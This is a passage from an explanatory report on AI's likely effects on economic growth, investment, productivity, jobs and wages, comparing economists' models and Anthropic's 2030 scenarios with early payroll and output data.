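But the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. A software explosion might soon produce AI that understood both tasks, but the economy would still need millions of capable robots. Almost everyone would also have to change jobs within ten years. These obstacles make growth of 39 per cent unlikely within a decade of a software explosion, but they are a much weaker argument against double-digit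 growth over several decades.

### What people would buy and who would invest

Moll and Imas also doubt that people would keep spending enough on the goods and services that AI produces. National statistics weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. If AI-made goods account for 20 per cent of spending and their output rises by 50 per cent a year, they add 10 percentage points to GDP growth. But if falling prices reduce their share to 4 per cent, the same rise in output adds only 2 points. People might spend the savings on live performances, personal care or land, which AI can't supply in unlimited amounts.

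New products could keep the share from falling so far. People might buy medicines, home robots or other things that don't exist today, and many may not care whether a person provides a service. It is uncertain how much people would pay for human contact, because few have been able to choose an AI system that does the job equally well. Moll and Imas also acknowledge that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI.

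Too little investment could also limit growth. In the earlier example of full automation, reinvesting 20 cents of each dollar produces growth of 3 per cent, while reinvesting 40 cents produces 11 per cent. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports a similarly wide range from a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in which the result depends on how saving responds. Falling wages could reduce what workers spend, but AI's owners could use their profits to buy more machines, which they would have to do for growth to accelerate.

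According to Wachter, five technology companies invested 381 billion dollars in 2025, equal to 1.2 per cent of US GDP, and their investment is on course to reach 2.4 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, warns that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to this investment. If customers benefit too slowly, the companies may have to cut investment before AI takes over much of the economy.

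Weak links expose the economy to cyberattacks. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can be very costly, and that someone could use AI to hack the financial system. One attack would reduce output for a while, and the recovery would then raise growth. Repeated attacks could do more lasting harm, especially if companies became afraid to connect AI to important systems. Better AI would also help companies find and fix their weaknesses, so the overall effect on growth is hard to predict.

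### Output and adoption so far

AI has not yet clearly raised economic growth. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens reports that US GDP grew by 2.2 per cent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 2.4 per cent over the previous five years. He agrees that AI spending is strong but rejects the claim that it alone has kept the economy out of recession.

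In *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, the Slovenian newspaper Delo reports that US output per hour rose at a yearly rate of 1.8 per cent in late 2025. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it grew by about 3 per cent a year. A productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively rose by 0.2 per cent over the year.

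Most companies that use AI aren't yet seeing real gains, according to the economist Daron Acemoglu. In Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon*, he says many are still experimenting and working out how to reorganise their work. He expects AI to add only about 1.5 per cent to GDP over ten years, but calls his estimate of what AI will be able to do "no more than a guesstimate".

Economists who use the same formula can get very different results. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to the inputs they used. Even at the higher rate, AI would add only about 7 per cent to productivity over ten years.

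These figures are evidence against a large effect so far, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a software explosion. Most of the output data end in 2025, only a few months after Anthropic's progress began to accelerate on METR's measure. Companies have had little time to use the newest models, and nobody has fully automated AI research.

Official statistics may also misstate AI's economic effect. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting the huge spending on data centres, and understate how much AI helps the rest of the economy. Companies often record model training as an ordinary expense, so GDP doesn't count it as investment.

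### What to look for in the next few years

One of the easiest forecasts to check is Elon Musk's guess that AI will roughly double US growth to 4 per cent in 2027, reported in The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. But 4 per cent growth wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had made the economy much more productive. On Wachter's figures, the technology companies' spending will rise by about 1 per cent of GDP that year. If they spent all the extra money on American products and no one else spent less, construction and equipment purchases alone could provide half the increase in growth Musk expects.

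Moll has bet that US GDP per person won't rise by 15 per cent or more in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) explains that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't by itself reach 15 per cent. Moll would win with growth of either 5 or 14 per cent, so the bet can't test his and Imas's claim about growth above 10 per cent. The same article reports that Gad Levanon expects average growth of 3 to 4 per cent through 2031 if there is no recession.

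The three views of AI progress predict different combinations of changes.

| View | Growth in the next few years | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone is enough | Little change at first, then possibly a short burst as companies adopt much better AI | AI capabilities rise much faster than investment, and productivity rises first in office work |
| Chips, factories and the economy must join in | A gradual rise, led by investment | Chip, power and robot production keep growing faster, and robots help build more factories |
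| The speed-up stays narrow or fades | Close to today's rate | AI improves mainly at tasks that are easy to check, and investment slows if profits disappoint |

A rise in productivity outside the AI industry would be stronger evidence than a rise in GDP, because companies can't produce it just by building data centres. If productivity grew by 3 per cent a year for several years, AI would be having about as large an effect as computers did in the 1990s. That growth would fit both Moll and Imas's baseline and the early years of a much faster acceleration. To tell which was happening, economists would have to check whether AI was also taking over more physical work, and how quickly.

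## What happens to jobs and wages

Faster growth doesn't guarantee higher pay, because workers may receive a smaller part of what the economy produces:

**average wage = output per worker × labour share**

Suppose ten workers produce $1 million of goods a year and receive 60% of it, or $60,000 each. AI then raises output to $1.5 million, but the workers' share falls to 45%. Each now earns $67,500, so wages have risen by an eighth even though the labour share has fallen by a quarter. If output had risen only to $1.2 million, the same 45% share would have cut each worker's wage to $54,000.

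The three views of AI progress differ in how many kinds of job AI takes over, how quickly people have to find new work, and who owns the chips and machines that generate the income not paid as wages.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could change US jobs and pay by 2030, but assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, so Anthropic, an AI developer, has a stake in how people receive it. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies two of the five authors, Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, as Anthropic economists, and Charles Jones had joined the company in June.

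The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In it, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 per cent of US workers. AI can help a person do a task or do it without them, and automation can also create new tasks for people. Workers who lose their jobs have to search for new ones, mostly in other occupations.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
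|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The 30 per cent in the extreme scenario amounts to almost half of all cognitive work. The next table gives the results, with GDP and wages compared with those in an economy without AI.

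| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
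| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Dario Amodei had earlier warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*. Unemployment reaches that range only in the extreme scenario.

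The 9.7 per cent rise in the average wage in that scenario is misleading, because it comes from dividing nearly the same total income among fewer workers. Workers' total income is only 0.5 per cent higher than it would be without AI. For every 100 people in the labour force, cognitive occupations lose about 13 jobs and other occupations add about five, so about eight more people are unemployed.

Income from capital, meanwhile, rises by 81 per cent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20 per cent better off. The researchers know of no precedent for transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

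### Self-improvement as an assumption

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page about the model, says the extreme scenario "would likely require recursively self-improving AI" and rapid adoption. But Korinek and colleagues choose in advance how much work AI can do and how productive it becomes, rather than calculating how AI improves itself. They describe any gains from self-improvement as "hard-coded" into their assumptions. The 15 per cent growth rate therefore isn't evidence that self-improvement would make the economy grow that fast.

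In the model, a richer economy can spend more on research in general, but by 2030 this makes workers only about 0.6 per cent more productive, even in the extreme scenario. The authors think the true effect is probably larger, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. More than one reviewer made the same criticism.

AI's effect on jobs and wages depends as much on how widely people use it as on what it can do. The authors estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 per cent of work in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires a roughly 20-fold increase in three and a half years. If a software explosion made AI able to affect half of all work, but people used it for only a fifth of that, AI would be involved in 10 per cent of work, less than in the substantial scenario.

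A software explosion might also produce AI far better than the model assumes, since in the extreme scenario AI only slightly more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers would be better off if AI were much better than people at the jobs it took, because cheaper AI work would make the whole economy richer and raise demand for the work that only people could do.

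The model's equations support this. Suppose companies can get as many chips and machines as they want without driving up the price, and displaced workers have found new jobs. If AI still handles 30 per cent of work but makes that work ten times as productive, the average wage is about 66 per cent higher than without AI, compared with about 30 per cent higher in the original scenario. This assumes that better AI doesn't also take over more tasks, but in a broad software explosion it probably would.

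Workers fare worst when AI takes over a task but does it only slightly more cheaply. In one variation on the substantial scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but workers' total income falls. Keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI would take 84 per cent of the economic gain.

### Scarce chips and slow-moving wages

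When companies want more chips and machines, the owners of existing ones can charge more until new ones arrive. The longer the new ones take to arrive, the less of AI's benefit goes to workers. Korinek and colleagues test the effect of this delay by varying how much extra capital investors provide when its rental price rises by 1 per cent.

| Extra capital | Average wage in the extreme scenario | Labour share |
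|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| As much as companies want | +30.1% | 49.1% |

A software-only loop would at first look more like the top row, because AI would improve faster than companies could build chips and data centres. The chip-production loop would move the economy towards the bottom row, so it could raise wages for people whose work AI hadn't yet taken over, while also bringing the automation of that work closer.

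Cognitive workers could lose pay, jobs or both, depending on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, these workers would earn 42 per cent less than they would without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would earn 2.8 per cent more than without AI, but 24 per cent would be unemployed. The authors assume that wages make half of the remaining adjustment each year, and say economists don't agree on the right figure.

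The model probably understates the hardship for some workers. In the model, everyone in the same group of occupations earns the same wage, so a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as an experienced electrician. The model also leaves out what happens to businesses when unemployed people spend less. But some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and others saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment.

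### Wages on the way to full automation

Over a longer period, AI might learn to do every job. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment in machines. Automation makes workers less scarce, but investment in machines raises the value of the work that only people can do.

The table illustrates this with a simplified version of their model. At first, there are enough machines to do the work of three times the workforce, but only on tasks machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output and wages are shown as multiples of their levels when machines can't do any tasks.

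| Tasks machines can do | Output | Labour share | Wage | Wage with three times as many machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 57% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 4 | 25% | 1 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 4 | 25% | 1 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest, then fall as more people compete for the few tasks that remain. Once machines can do 75 per cent of tasks, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine that does the same work. With three times as many machines, this point comes at 90 per cent, so workers benefit from automation for longer. Full automation brings wages back to 1 in both cases.

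In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy grows about ten times as fast as usual if AI learns to do every task within 5 or 20 years, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks, but the rest are much harder to automate. Wages fall in that case, then recover once investment catches up. Even a temporary fall could last for much of someone's career.

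Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slower automation would also help workers, though it would reduce output by a growing share.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also assumes that AI can do all work, but reaches a less alarming conclusion about wages. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, starts from the fact that computing power is limited and therefore has a price. An employer will pay a person up to what the computing power for the same work would cost. If replacing an accountant takes $20 of computing power an hour, an accountant can still earn up to $20 an hour.

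In Restrepo's model, a narrow improvement in AI can hurt the affected workers more than a broad one. Suppose better software cuts the computing power needed for accounting to a quarter but doesn't improve AI at anything else. The most an accountant can earn then falls from 20 dollars to about 5, unless the accountant can move to work that is harder to automate. But if AI becomes four times as efficient at everything, each unit of computing power produces four times as much and becomes four times as valuable, so the accountant can still earn 20 dollars.

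Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher once AI can do all work than they were before, whereas Korinek and Suh predict a collapse. Much of this difference comes from their baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy where computers do none of the work, while Korinek and Suh compare them with the peak they reach during automation. In the table, wages after full automation are no lower than at the start but less than half their peak.

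Both models imply that workers would receive a shrinking share of income as machines multiplied. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, the brains of a billion workers perform 10²⁵ operations a second, 10,000 times as many as today's computers can. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain, the workers' share could stay above half until computing power had grown 10,000-fold, but it would fall sooner if AI were more efficient.

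Some jobs might never be automated. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may not be important enough to spend computing power on (Fortune, 2026). But the people who kept these jobs wouldn't share in further growth, because employers would switch to AI if their wages rose above its cost.

### When lower pay reduces saving

A fall in wages could also reduce later output. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes how smart machines could leave everyone worse off in the long run. In its model, young workers save part of their pay, and these savings become the next generation's buildings and equipment. If machines push down wages, young workers save less and the economy has less capital.

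Suppose AI makes the economy 10 per cent more productive but lowers young workers' pay and savings by 30 per cent. If the amount of capital eventually falls by 30 per cent too, and output depends on capital with an elasticity of one third, output ends up about 2 per cent lower than before because the loss of investment outweighs the gain in productivity.

This outcome depends on who saves. If AI's owners reinvest their profits, as the economic loop requires, capital grows even when wages fall. Technology companies' huge spending on data centres fits this case better, so a general shortage of saving looks unlikely while AI investment is booming. The danger would be greater if profits disappointed investors or if owners consumed their gains. Benzell and colleagues find that well-designed redistribution could prevent the decline.

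In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Laurence Kotlikoff also doubts that new tasks will replace the ones people lose. He argues that few people can invent new tasks or products, and that AI can already out-innovate people in some areas. If he is right, Anthropic's modest scenario is too optimistic in assuming one new task for every two that AI automates.

### Which workers each loop would reach

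If AI progress stays narrow, it would affect programmers and analysts first. Whether they lost their jobs would depend on how much more of their work customers wanted at a lower price. Suppose AI halves the work needed to write a program, and the price halves too. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 41 per cent more software, and companies need 29 per cent fewer programmers. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as much, and companies need twice as many programmers.

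Beginners may be at greater risk than experienced workers because companies often give beginners the simpler tasks. Automating those tasks could later cause a shortage of experienced workers, because if starting pay fell, fewer people would choose careers that pay well only after years of practice. The economy could even produce less if automating beginners' work had saved companies little.

A broad software loop would affect far more people at once and give them less time to adjust. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times, about 7 per cent of cognitive workers a year leave their jobs and become unemployed. If the 21.5 per cent fall in cognitive jobs took ten years, it would average about 2.4 per cent a year, and companies could manage it by not replacing some workers who left. In the extreme scenario, most of the fall comes within about two years after 2027, so companies also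 have to lay people off.

Retraining would be hardest for many of the people who needed it most. Unemployed sales and office workers who find new jobs move outside cognitive occupations 28 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for managers and professionals. Retraining also takes months or years, and AI might take over some of the new jobs before people finished training for them.

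A full industrial loop would eventually automate the work of electricians, builders and factory workers, but it could raise their pay first. New chip factories, power plants and data centres need people to build them, and Anthropic expects faster design and permitting to increase the number of construction projects. Korinek and colleagues leave out advanced robots and stop at 2030, so their 34 per cent rise in wages outside cognitive work doesn't show how long the higher pay would last.

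People who own shares could make up for some of their lost wages. In the extreme scenario, the yearly return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 per cent, an increase of about 28 per cent. A cognitive worker who kept their job but took the 11.5 per cent pay cut would need about 29 per cent of their income to come from investments to break even, ignoring any rise in the value of the investments. Many people get a far smaller share of their income from investments. If a single company pulled far ahead in a software explosion, even people with ordinary investments might miss most of the gains.

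### What employment data show so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who study US payroll records at Stanford, have the strongest evidence that AI is affecting young workers. In August 2026, they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread loss of jobs. In an earlier version, they found that employment was still growing in jobs where people used AI mainly to help with their work.

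This pattern fits the early stage of a narrow speed-up, but it could have other causes, such as remote work. Most of the jobs exposed to AI involve working on a computer, so people can do many of them from home. Beginners may learn less when their colleagues work elsewhere, which would give employers a reason to prefer experienced people even without AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much people work from home. Timing could also help, because remote work spread in 2020, well before most companies began using AI.

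High unemployment among recent graduates would be weaker evidence than the payroll data, because when companies stop hiring for any reason, new graduates suffer before people who already have jobs. It would be more useful to compare graduates who trained for jobs that AI can do with those from the same city and year who trained for other jobs.

Economy-wide figures show little effect of AI on employment so far, and Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. This doesn't rule out a much larger effect later, since their three scenarios are almost identical until mid-2026 and differ only slightly until 2027. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than 0.4 per cent, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide.
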